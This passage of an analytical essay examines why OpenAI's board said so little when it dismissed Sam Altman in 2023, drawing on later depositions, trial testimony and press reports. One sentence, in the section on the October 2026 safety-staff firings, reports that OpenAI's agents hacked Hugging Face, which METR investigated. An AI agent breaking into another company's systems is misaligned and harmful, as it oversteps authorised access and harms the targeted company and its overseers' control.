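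Marcus added the example of a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, although he held an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. OpenAI called the investment small. The omission may reflect how candid Altman generally was, but the board's statement was about his candor with the board, and here he was speaking to senators.

Safety remained part of the story in the new accounts. In a December article, reprinted in the Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, The New York Times described the directors as united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans, and said the board had grown "jumpier" after ChatGPT's release. The source who spoke to Axios in November had already said that the directors believed their main job was to make sure increasingly capable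 AI was developed safely, and that they didn't think they could do it if they couldn't trust what Altman told them.

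## Why did the board say so little, and what could it have said?

The four directors had more than four days to add an example to their statement, from noon on Friday 17 November until late the following Tuesday, when OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. They sent staff a second memo on the Sunday but still gave no example. People involved have since offered several reasons, but most explain the directors' silence for only part of that time. For example, a need for surprise may explain why the directors consulted hardly anyone before Friday's call, but not why they gave no example after the firing became public that afternoon.

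### Lawyers and lawsuits

At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever criticised his fellow directors for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. An outside lawyer reportedly told the directors to keep quiet and not to answer the publicity campaign by Altman's supporters. That would help explain their silence during the campaign that weekend, but it doesn't show that a lawyer chose the words "not consistently candid" or removed an example from a draft.

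Toner's and McCauley's testimony helps only a little here. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a short summary of a post on The Verge, suggests that both women's testimony pointed to poor legal guidance, but that it was unclear whether the board had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. Sutskever's remark a few days later answers that question but doesn't reveal what the advice was. Atkins's *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) reports that experts blamed poor governance more than poor lawyers. Even if lawyers recommended silence, the directors were responsible for deciding whether it would do the company too much harm.

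Fear of a defamation suit could explain why the board gave no example. Under American law, a public figure who sues has to prove that a damaging statement was false and that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility, and a vague statement is hard to prove false. But this fear doesn't explain why the board accused Altman in public at all. Directors who mainly wanted to avoid being sued could have announced his departure without giving a reason, as many companies do.

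There is also little direct evidence of such a fear. In texts with Murati overnight from Sunday to Monday, Altman worried about the opposite and wondered whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me", according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

### Secrecy and the people who had complained

The directors feared that Altman would stop them if he found out what they were planning. In his deposition of October 2025, Sutskever said he had kept his memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the directors expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them, and so told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers.

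Altman fought back once he learned of the board's decision. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of him and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This makes the board's fear of warning him look reasonable, although a chief executive who believed he had been treated unfairly might have made the same calls.

Secrecy also left the board without allies. According to The Verge, Toner testified that the directors had sought no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. When the news broke, almost nobody outside the board could explain or defend the decision.

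The directors' sources still needed protection after the dismissal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) cites a person familiar with the directors' thinking, who said that some senior executives had problems with Altman, and that employees approached the board warily because they feared what would happen if he found out. Publishing an example from one of these conversations might have revealed who supplied it.

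Murati was the most important of these sources. She had given Sutskever many of his screenshots, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. After the dismissal, Toner said, Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had mattered. The directors did not tell the staff either. Murati was then the first to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return.

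Naming Murati might not have helped the board. In her deposition, she stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related". She wanted him back. If the directors had publicly cited her as a witness, she might have replied that she had complained about a difficult boss and had never asked them to dismiss him.

Still, confidentiality can explain only why the board left out examples that came from colleagues. The directors had learned some things themselves, and they could have described those without exposing anyone.

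### Bargaining over the wording

Over the weekend Altman and the board also argued privately about what to tell the public and when. Bloomberg's sources said that during talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views when he was lobbying for a director's removal. One person said the directors worried that an apology for one incident would make it look like the only reason for the dismissal, when they thought the problems went deeper. Altman also wanted a statement absolving him of wrongdoing, which the directors refused to give.

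If this account is right, the directors missed a chance to get an admission from Altman, the best evidence they were likely to find. It would have needed no witness and exposed no source. They could have dealt with their worry by adding that this was one incident among several.

Altman might not have admitted very much, however. In the conversations in question, he allegedly told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go", but an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". To get his job back, he may have been willing to apologise for something he remembered differently. According to The Verge, he testified in 2026 that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board, which is much less than admitting that he misrepresented anyone.

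The talks about reinstating Altman gave the directors another reason to say little, since they could hardly publish a detailed case against his honesty while discussing his return. Altman complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But the talks began after the announcement, so they can't explain its wording.

### A long deliberation with a rushed ending

A lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever in his deposition whether the process leading to the removal had been correct. He said it was "rushed" and that he thought this was because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters".

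The decision described as "rushed" had been long in the making. Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty and had considered acting against him for at least as long (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). According to Bloomberg, the directors began discussing a possible removal earlier in the autumn of 2023. These accounts are compatible with the description if the directors spent months deciding whether to dismiss Altman and very little time planning what to do afterwards. On 16 November, according to Field, the four signed a document ending his employment and appointing Murati. They announced it the next day.

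The directors had not foreseen how strongly the staff would back Altman, so they may also have thought they would not need to explain much.

Inexperience explains only part of why the board said so little. McCauley had been on OpenAI's board for five years, and D'Angelo ran one company and was a director of another, so neither was new to boards. But they may never have dismissed a famous chief executive in public. That would explain Friday's statement better than Sunday's memo, because by Sunday the directors had faced two days of questions and knew what people wanted explained.

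Sutskever had his own reasons for blaming the process. He had changed sides within days of the dismissal, and at the trial he revealed that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. By criticising how the board acted, he could stand by his complaints about Altman without defending the disaster that followed. But Murati's testimony supports his criticism, as she said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to The Verge.

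### Many small items, or too little evidence?

The directors also found it hard to choose an example. Toner testified that no single action led to the dismissal, and McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events". Sutskever said he had tried in his memo to build a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence". Any one of them alone might have looked too petty to justify removing the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

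Several incidents can be convincing together even if none is convincing alone. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that Altman habitually misled people and an 80% chance that he was merely careless, and that each incident is twice as likely if he habitually misled people. Hearing about one incident would raise the 20% to 33%, and hearing about six independent ones would raise it to 94%.

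The calculation depends heavily on the incidents being independent. If one colleague reported four of the six, and that colleague may have misunderstood or had a grudge, those four might count as only one. The outsider then has three independent pieces of evidence, and the probability reaches only 67%.

A less flattering explanation is that the directors withheld their evidence because it was too thin or second-hand to withstand public scrutiny. Sutskever's testimony gives this some support. He said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other executives they concerned. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Toner testified that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, or pulled their personnel files. If the directors had published a claim and an executive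 had promptly denied it, their other claims might have lost credibility too.

However, some of the evidence was first-hand. McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner had to go, and the directors knew what Altman had told them about new products. There is also little sign that Toner and McCauley privately thought their case was weak, since both repeated it under oath. The quality of the evidence may explain why the directors withheld some incidents, but not why they withheld all of them.

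### One checkable example

In her deposition, McCauley confirmed each of six matters that a lawyer listed as having contributed to the decision. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces the exchange and Toner's testimony about a seventh matter, Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. The directors could have listed all seven in a paragraph. The table shows who could have checked each allegation and why the board might have hesitated to publish it.

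| What Altman allegedly did | Who or what could have settled it | Drawback for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Anyone who was a director at the time | It had happened a year earlier, and the board had kept him on |
| Failed to disclose that he owned the startup fund | The fund's legal papers | It might have suggested a financial scandal |
| Told the board that three enhancements to GPT-4 had all passed safety review | The DSB's records | It might have alarmed customers |
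| Failed to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that skipped joint safety review | The people who ran the test | It might have alarmed customers |
| Claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley and whoever he told | It looked like a boardroom quarrel |
| Claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | The legal department | The screenshots came from Murati |
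| Delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board | The other directors | It was not clearly a matter of candour |

The startup fund was probably the best example for the board to give. According to Toner, D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed the board to ask how it was structured, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. This troubled them because he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The board could have written something like "Mr Altman did not tell us that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and we found out only when a director asked."

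Altman would have had the answer he gave in his 2026 testimony, that he held the position temporarily because giving it to an executive with OpenAI equity would have had tax consequences, and that he never received any money from the fund. Some readers would have found this a good explanation, but they would have known what the argument was about.

The ChatGPT launch would have been easier to understand. The Daily Journal called it "a vivid example" of the pattern Toner described to the jury in 2026. Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, also testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about not being told. She is the mother of some of Musk's children, so she was not a neutral witness at his trial. But in November 2023 a reporter could have asked her and the other former directors about it. The launch was a year old by then, though, and people would have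 asked why the directors had waited so long.

### Ruling things out

Without exposing anyone, the board could have said on Friday that it was not accusing Altman of a crime or sexual misconduct, and that no technical breakthrough had prompted its decision. This would have undercut much of the first weekend's speculation. Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", as Fortune (2023) reported. By then Lightcap and Shear had issued their own denials.

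The directors would have had to choose their words carefully. They could not easily have said that money played no part, because they were worried about the startup fund. Saying flatly that the matter had nothing to do with safety would also have been misleading, because several of the incidents concerned what Altman had said about safety reviews. And each explanation they ruled out would have made the remaining charge sound milder, leaving some readers to wonder why a board would dismiss such a successful chief executive without a crime or a scandal.

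### Naming an outside reviewer

The board could have announced on Friday that an independent law firm would examine the dismissal. On Monday, Shear promised an investigation, but OpenAI did not name WilmerHale's lawyers until 8 December, three weeks after the dismissal. With an earlier appointment, staff would have known that someone other than the directors would test the charge and hear Altman's answer. The people who had complained could also have taken their evidence to the firm without speaking publicly.

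A review would have taken some control away from the directors. It might have found that they had acted too quickly, after they had already removed Altman. If they had suspended him until the findings were ready, he would have had weeks to organise resistance, which was what they feared. A review can also give a board a new reason to stay silent. According to Bloomberg, the board declined in December 2023 to elaborate on its reasoning because an independent investigation was under way.

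### A private briefing

Microsoft was the most obvious party for the board to give a private explanation. Nadella testified in 2026 that he never received "a specific answer" about the reasons, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. Without one, he thought there may have been some "jealousies", Courthouse News reported.

He also testified that he had repeatedly asked directors for details, as Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports. This is hard to reconcile with his telling Swisher in November 2023 that he had not really engaged with the board over the weekend. He may remember asking more persistently than he did. Either way, the directors could have called him on Friday afternoon, once surprise no longer mattered.

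Explaining its decision to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, would have been risky for the board. Nadella was soon trying to keep Altman working with Microsoft, so anything the board told him might have reached Altman within hours. The board may also not have wanted to let an investor judge a nonprofit's decision.

A briefing for OpenAI's senior executives would have been easier to justify than a public explanation. American law gives some protection to honest statements among people who share an interest in the subject, so the directors could have spoken more freely to the executives than to reporters. A briefing for all 770 or so employees would almost certainly have leaked.

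Murati's reaction is some evidence of how such a briefing might have gone. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She had supplied some of the evidence herself. She still signed the letter demanding his return, and that morning she told a Microsoft executive that she was close to getting the board to resign. Hearing the reasons was evidently not enough for Murati, who thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Executives who had never complained about Altman might have been even harder to persuade.

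Of these options, the exclusions and the startup fund would have been the easiest for the board to disclose. Neither required a witness or a long investigation, and the directors could have published both in two or three sentences on the first day. They might still have lost the fight over Altman's job, but outsiders would have had a specific claim to examine.

### The dismissals of October 2026

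OpenAI gave a similarly brief explanation in October 2026, when Altman was again its chief executive, for dismissing three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not list them.

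At first outsiders could conclude little from this. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who declined to take a firm view because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. A congressman had already concluded that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It answered specific allegations they had heard, including that Wang had read an executive's email. They wrote that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they said, she told the executive within minutes. Access logs, support requests and the executive could confirm or disprove nearly all of this, although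 OpenAI controls most of that evidence.

Korbak's case has an outside witness, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. METR could describe what Korbak had told it, but that might not settle whether he broke a rule, because according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation.

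Other parts of the letter are harder to check. The three denied leaking information about less easily monitored AI systems to The Information, and a news organisation would not normally reveal its source. They also chose which allegations to answer. Still, they pointed outsiders to people they could question and records they could request, while OpenAI made only a general charge and said the violations were clear.

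In November 2023, the directors did not publicly describe any incident, and Altman said they had refused to tell him why they were dismissing him. But if he did offer to apologise for misrepresenting directors' views, he too could have told the public about at least one of the incidents behind the charge.

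## How much credibility did the silence cost the board?

The directors had some credibility at first, because many people who read the statement on Friday 17 November assumed a board would make such an accusation only for a grave reason. A post that day on the technology blog mjtsai (2023) included the remark that it "sounds like there's something really bad". By Monday evening nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter calling the directors incompetent.

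### Questions without answers

Employees first questioned Sutskever at a meeting on Friday, where some asked whether the dismissal was a coup. They also asked whether "these backroom removals" were a good way to govern the most important company in the world, and he agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it". That answer was frank about procedure but gave the staff no information about what Altman had done. Reporters did no better; Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Toner declined to comment when a journalist emailed her.

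Altman's side gave the public an account with names and times, which the board had not done. Brockman's post on the first night set out who had called whom and at what minute, and the headline of O'Brien's story the next morning included his line that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did". Brockman described how the board had acted but did not address its charge against Altman. Field recalls that hundreds of employees then joined an online campaign for Altman's return, posting hearts and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

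The executives lost patience too. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati already knew much of the explanation because she had supplied part of it, but Lightcap's memo to staff had shown that her colleagues mostly did not.

By Monday even Shear, the board's own choice as chief executive, was criticising it. He promised to investigate the process behind Altman's removal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust" (quoted by PYMNTS). He had heard the directors' reasons and taken the job, so he was objecting to how they had acted rather than to their case against Altman. Few employees could make that distinction, since they had not heard the case.

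### "Consistent with the mission"

A remark by Toner during these days particularly harmed the directors. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a meeting where the executive team told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying with "something to the effect of that it is consistent", and thought she had put it even more directly.

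Her answer is defensible in principle. The directors' first duty was to humanity, and if they believed they could not supervise the man building a dangerous technology, they could reasonably think the world would be better off without the company than with him running it. Sutskever accepted part of this under oath. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

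The executives could not judge whether the circumstances were extreme. To agree with Toner, they needed to know what Altman had done that could outweigh the loss of the company, and most of them had heard only that he was not candid. To them, Toner seemed willing to let their work and jobs go for a reason she would not give. Murati got a similar impression from her own talks with the board. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, she texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi".

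The directors may have meant something close to that. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said the board was prepared to test whether employees would really leave.

### The staff letter

InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the employees' letter to the directors at length. The signers wrote that OpenAI's leadership team had made "many requests for specific facts" behind the board's allegations, and that the directors had "never provided any written evidence".

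At least two of the signers knew that written evidence existed. Sutskever had compiled 52 pages of it with Murati's help, and he thought he had probably shown her the finished document, though he could not definitely remember. He had sent it to the independent directors using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. The complaint was probably accurate about what the directors had given the leadership team, but a junior employee reading it would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the board had nothing in writing.

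The lack of evidence was one of several grievances the employees raised. The signers also wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all this work", that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI", and that they had replaced Murati as interim chief executive against the company's interests. The leadership team had proposed that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board, and the employees now demanded that they do so. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, the employees suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman and former OpenAI director, as new directors.

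The assurance of jobs at Microsoft made the employees' threat to quit less risky for them. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, based on the outlet's own copy of the letter, quotes the signers as saying that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". They wrote that they "may choose to resign", so signing did not commit anyone to leaving.

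By mid-afternoon on Monday more than 95% of the staff had signed, according to Platformer, and the final share was about 97%.

### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever changed sides within hours of telling staff that Altman was not coming back. By 10:45 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) had reported his public regret and his threat to quit unless the board resigned. He had signed a letter demanding that the board resign while he was still a member, and The Irish Times noted that he had not said he would step down from it. Employees had spent the weekend pressing him to switch.

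At the trial in May 2026, he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal.

Musk's lawyer hinted at another motive by asking Sutskever whether he had worried, on the Saturday after the dismissal, about losing his equity in OpenAI. "I was not concerned," he replied. The answer is hard to weigh because Sutskever's lawyer instructed him not to say what he thought the stake was worth at the time.

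He may also have disliked what the other directors were considering. He testified that over the weekend they discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He was "very unhappy about it", and he remembered the others as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not give the merger talks as a reason for signing.

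None of these motives bears on whether Altman had been candid. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written in a memo of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he has not withdrawn it. In November 2023, though, the public did not know about the memo. People saw the director who had delivered the dismissal say he regretted it, and many could easily have concluded that the accusation was false. If the board had published an example to support the accusation, they could have seen that he regretted the consequences but still believed the charge.

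### Murati's reversal

Murati's change of position is harder to date, because she may never have considered herself on the board's side. She had complained to Altman about his management in 2022 and agreed to serve as interim chief executive. Yet by Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back. She texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's second memo, and told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". When the directors replaced her with Shear, she was the first to sign the staff letter.

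Murati gave her fullest explanation at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 relays Bloomberg's report in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati said she had realised that the board's decision could be catastrophic and that the company might fall apart, so she felt she had to act quickly. She said OpenAI would very probably have broken up if she had not. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* gives her word as "imploded". She added that, in hindsight, she would have pushed harder for more information, more transparency and a better transition plan. She avoided a question about whether she still trusted Altman.

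Toner testified that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and seemed not to understand, "either willfully or not", that she had a pivotal part in legitimising it herself. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

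The two accounts disagree more about responsibility than about events. Murati treats the threat of collapse as something she found and had to deal with, while Toner thinks Murati could have reduced it. Staff trusted Murati, and if she had told them on Friday that she shared some of the board's concerns, a few of the people who signed on Monday might have hesitated. Once she was working for Altman's return as interim chief executive, the collapse she feared became more likely if he didn't come back.

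Toner has an interest in this version, since it shifts some of the blame away from the directors. They had put Murati in charge at a day's notice without making sure she would defend their decision, and they could have explained it themselves. Murati's texts also show her working for the other side from Sunday onwards rather than staying passive.

Her wish for more information is a little odd, because the directors had explained their reasons to her that weekend. She may have meant that the staff needed more information, or that she wanted to know what the board planned to do next.

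### Silence or incentives?

The simplest explanation for the outcome is that nobody backed the directors because they would not explain themselves. The rival explanation is that OpenAI's staff and investors would have fought for Altman whatever the directors published, because they liked him and stood to lose a lot of money. Fortune (2023) takes a version of this second view, crediting the threat of a brain drain and Nadella's "blanket job guarantee" with ending the crisis.

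Employees had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk. The valuation had roughly tripled since April, so, ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million then would have held about $3 million worth in November, and could soon have sold some of them for cash. A collapse of the company could have wiped that out. Microsoft had offered employees jobs, but a job there was no substitute for shares in a thriving OpenAI, so anyone who cared mainly about money had good reason to want Altman back rather than to leave with him.

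With the offer in place and other companies competing to hire them, employees also risked almost nothing by threatening to leave. Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

Loyalty is harder to measure, but three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned in solidarity with Sam Altman on the Friday he was fired, before Microsoft had promised staff anything. They risked their own money by leaving so early, and the board's later silence can hardly have been their reason.

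Colleagues may have pushed some people into signing. They certainly pressured Sutskever, and Toner later alleged that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, did not sign. But he agreed that the board should have resigned, and objected to details of the letter, including its failure to ask for an independent new board. The roughly 23 people who did not sign therefore did not necessarily support the directors.

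The letter's wording doesn't show which motive mattered. An employee worried about a share sale would sign the same complaint about missing evidence as one who sincerely wanted the evidence, and that complaint is more respectable to put in writing than concern about money. Other evidence could better distinguish the motives.

| Evidence | If silence decided it | If money and loyalty decided it | What is known |
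|---|---|---|---|
| Signing by employees with little equity | About as common as among the rest | Less common, if money was the main motive | No public breakdown |
| People who knew the board's reasons | Would mostly stand by the board | Would abandon it anyway | Sutskever and Murati both signed |
| Reactions in the first day | Few, while people waited to hear more | Strong at once | Three researchers quit; investors lobbied for Altman |
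| Signatures before and after Microsoft's offer | Little change | A jump after the offer | The reported counts all come after it |
| Observers with no stake in OpenAI | Would lose faith in the board | Would have no particular reason to | Several forum writers and journalists lost faith |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that silence cost the board its support. Sutskever and Murati knew more about the case against Altman than almost anybody, yet both stopped backing the board. They are only two people, and both had unusual amounts at stake. Both also said they switched because the company was about to fall apart, and that was because hundreds of employees who had not heard the board's reasons were threatening to leave. The silence might therefore have turned the staff against the board, and the staff's threat to leave might then have led Sutskever and Murati to switch.

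We can't tell from the timing how much the silence damaged the board's credibility. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, the directors issued a second memo without an example, appointed an outsider whom the executives had not wanted, and lost Altman to Microsoft. Any of these events could have increased the number of signatures on the employees' letter, and they happened within hours of one another. The letter was also not purely spontaneous. During a 14-hour exchange of texts with Murati, Altman asked whether it was time to send it to the board, and she told him it "wouldn't matter".

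A breakdown of signatures by equity and length of service would help, as would drafts of the letter or private messages in which employees discussed whether to sign. An anonymous survey taken that week would have been even better. No such evidence is public.

On the available evidence, money and loyalty were probably enough to defeat the board. Investors acted less than a day into the silence, and the best-informed insiders gave in when the company seemed about to collapse. The silence made the defeat more complete because the directors were asking employees to accept a large financial loss and the departure of a leader they admired, without giving them a reason. A good example of the lack of candor would have persuaded some people to stay, though it is hard to believe that one paragraph about the startup fund would have kept half the employees.

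### Power and credibility

That week the directors lost both the ability to keep their decision in place and other people's belief that they had made it for a good reason. They could have lost either without the other. Even a board that is right and widely believed can still have to give way if everyone who works for it is about to leave.

The directors lost no legal authority until they agreed to give it up. Four remained after Altman and Brockman left the board, so the three independent directors still had a majority when Sutskever changed sides. Investors were nevertheless looking for a legal route, and one person at a venture fund told the Financial Times that action "could come as soon as tomorrow", without saying what form it would take. The staff had more leverage, because if they left, the three directors would legally control a company with almost no employees.

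The board lost power and credibility with employees at the same time. The signers called it incompetent, and its loss of credibility with them was mostly about competence. Many may have thought Altman could be slippery and still preferred him to directors who could not explain themselves or run a transition. In his first message to the company, which OpenAI published, Taylor thanked the employees, who he said "came together to help find a path forward".

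Microsoft and the investors had little reason to trust the directors in the first place, so the board had little credibility to lose with them. It did lose their cooperation, and by Monday afternoon Khosla was calling on Shear to quit. To keep that cooperation, the board would have needed to give Nadella a very good reason. The crisis also put off some investors who had no money in OpenAI. Ibrahim Ajami of Mubadala Capital, part of an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, said it showed why "it's very difficult to underwrite these companies today".

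OpenAI clients contacted Anthropic and another AI company, Cohere, because they wanted a second supplier in case the trouble went on. They doubted that OpenAI would keep running, which they could do whether or not they believed its board.

The board most clearly lost credibility with journalists and with writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum. They had no shares to protect and no job offers from Microsoft, so the board's silence explains their loss of faith much better than incentives do. But they had no power over the result, and some of them, like Marcus, lost faith only temporarily.

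## What did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley say later?

Neither Toner nor McCauley publicly described an incident under her own name until late May 2024, six months after the dismissal, when Toner described several in a single answer on a podcast. By then both women had left the board and Altman had rejoined it.

### Three accounts in six months

In her first interview, with The Wall Street Journal, Toner said the directors had acted out of a lack of trust and had wanted to strengthen OpenAI. She declined to give specifics and did not answer questions about her dealings with Altman. Robison (2023) covered the interview for Fortune on 7 December, and Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* reprints the Journal's text.

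Toner was more forthcoming about the crisis itself. She said a lawyer for OpenAI had told her that the directors might breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart over the dismissal. She took this as an "intimidation tactic" and replied with her well-known remark that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered her saying it to the executive team. Both accounts can be right, since executives were in the room. But in her account the remark had a narrower meaning, that the directors' legal duty was to the mission and the mission did not by definition depend on OpenAI.

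In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in The Economist on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure would be a model for other companies. They had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called on governments to regulate. Business Insider reported that they stood by Altman's removal and cited statements from senior leaders. They also wrote that long-standing patterns in his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. This charge was broader than the one in November, but they still described no specific incident that readers could check.

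Two days later, Toner described specific incidents on The TED AI Show, a podcast hosted by Bilawal Sidhu. She said that for years Altman had been withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company, and "in some cases outright lying to the board". The accusation of lying goes well beyond "not consistently candid". Her examples were the launch of ChatGPT, the OpenAI Startup Fund, inaccurate information about safety processes, and lies to other directors as he tried to get her off the board.

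Toner also said that in October 2023 two executives had told the directors they could not trust Altman. By her account, they used the phrase "psychological abuse", sent screenshots, and said he was not the right person to lead the company to AGI. She did not name them, but said they had since tried to play down what they told the board. Murati, whom the press had identified as one of the two, had already given staff a milder account. According to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review posted online, Murati told staff that she had only answered directors who contacted her, and that Altman already knew all her criticisms.

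Sidhu explained Toner's silence by saying that an investigation was under way and that she had been "advised to keep mum". He did not say who advised her. His explanation covers a little over half the delay. OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024, sixteen weeks after the dismissal, and the podcast came out more than eleven weeks after that. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces a post in which Toner called the podcast her first long interview since the investigation closed. The rest of the delay may just be the time it takes to arrange articles and podcasts.

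Reporters revealed that same month that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they criticised the company. That gave many former employees a stronger reason to keep quiet than Toner and McCauley, who owned no equity and would have had little to fear from such a threat.

### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said the board had no advance notice and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She must have meant the directors who worked elsewhere, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who were also on the board, were running OpenAI.

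Altman has not disputed this. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes an interview in which he said that OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research release. He added that the model it was based on, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a plan for releasing models gradually. The review also cites a report in The Atlantic that some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

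This is a good answer to the suggestion that Altman hid a momentous event, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have known it would be one. It answers the charge that he lacked candour less well, because if he was already discussing a release plan with the directors, he could have told them in one line of an email that a public chatbot was coming.

By the review's standard, the episode would be clear misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the directors, and no such rule is public. That standard demands too much of the directors, since Delaware's courts expect officers to tell a board what it would want to know even when it hasn't asked. But it still matters what the directors would have wanted to know in November 2022. Leaving out this release looks odd if Altman usually told them about much smaller ones, but it looks like an oversight if they met rarely and discussed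 mainly money and strategy.

Zilis, who was a director at the time of the launch, testified in 2026 that it was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. Toner, who was not surprised to learn of it from Twitter, testified that the board's lack of information had led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", Robertson and Lopatto reported.

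Her lack of surprise suggests that the directors had put up with this for some time. Toner said on the podcast that they had been trying to set up better structures and processes, but she did not say what they had asked Altman to do differently. Both sides now agree on what happened but not on how much it mattered.

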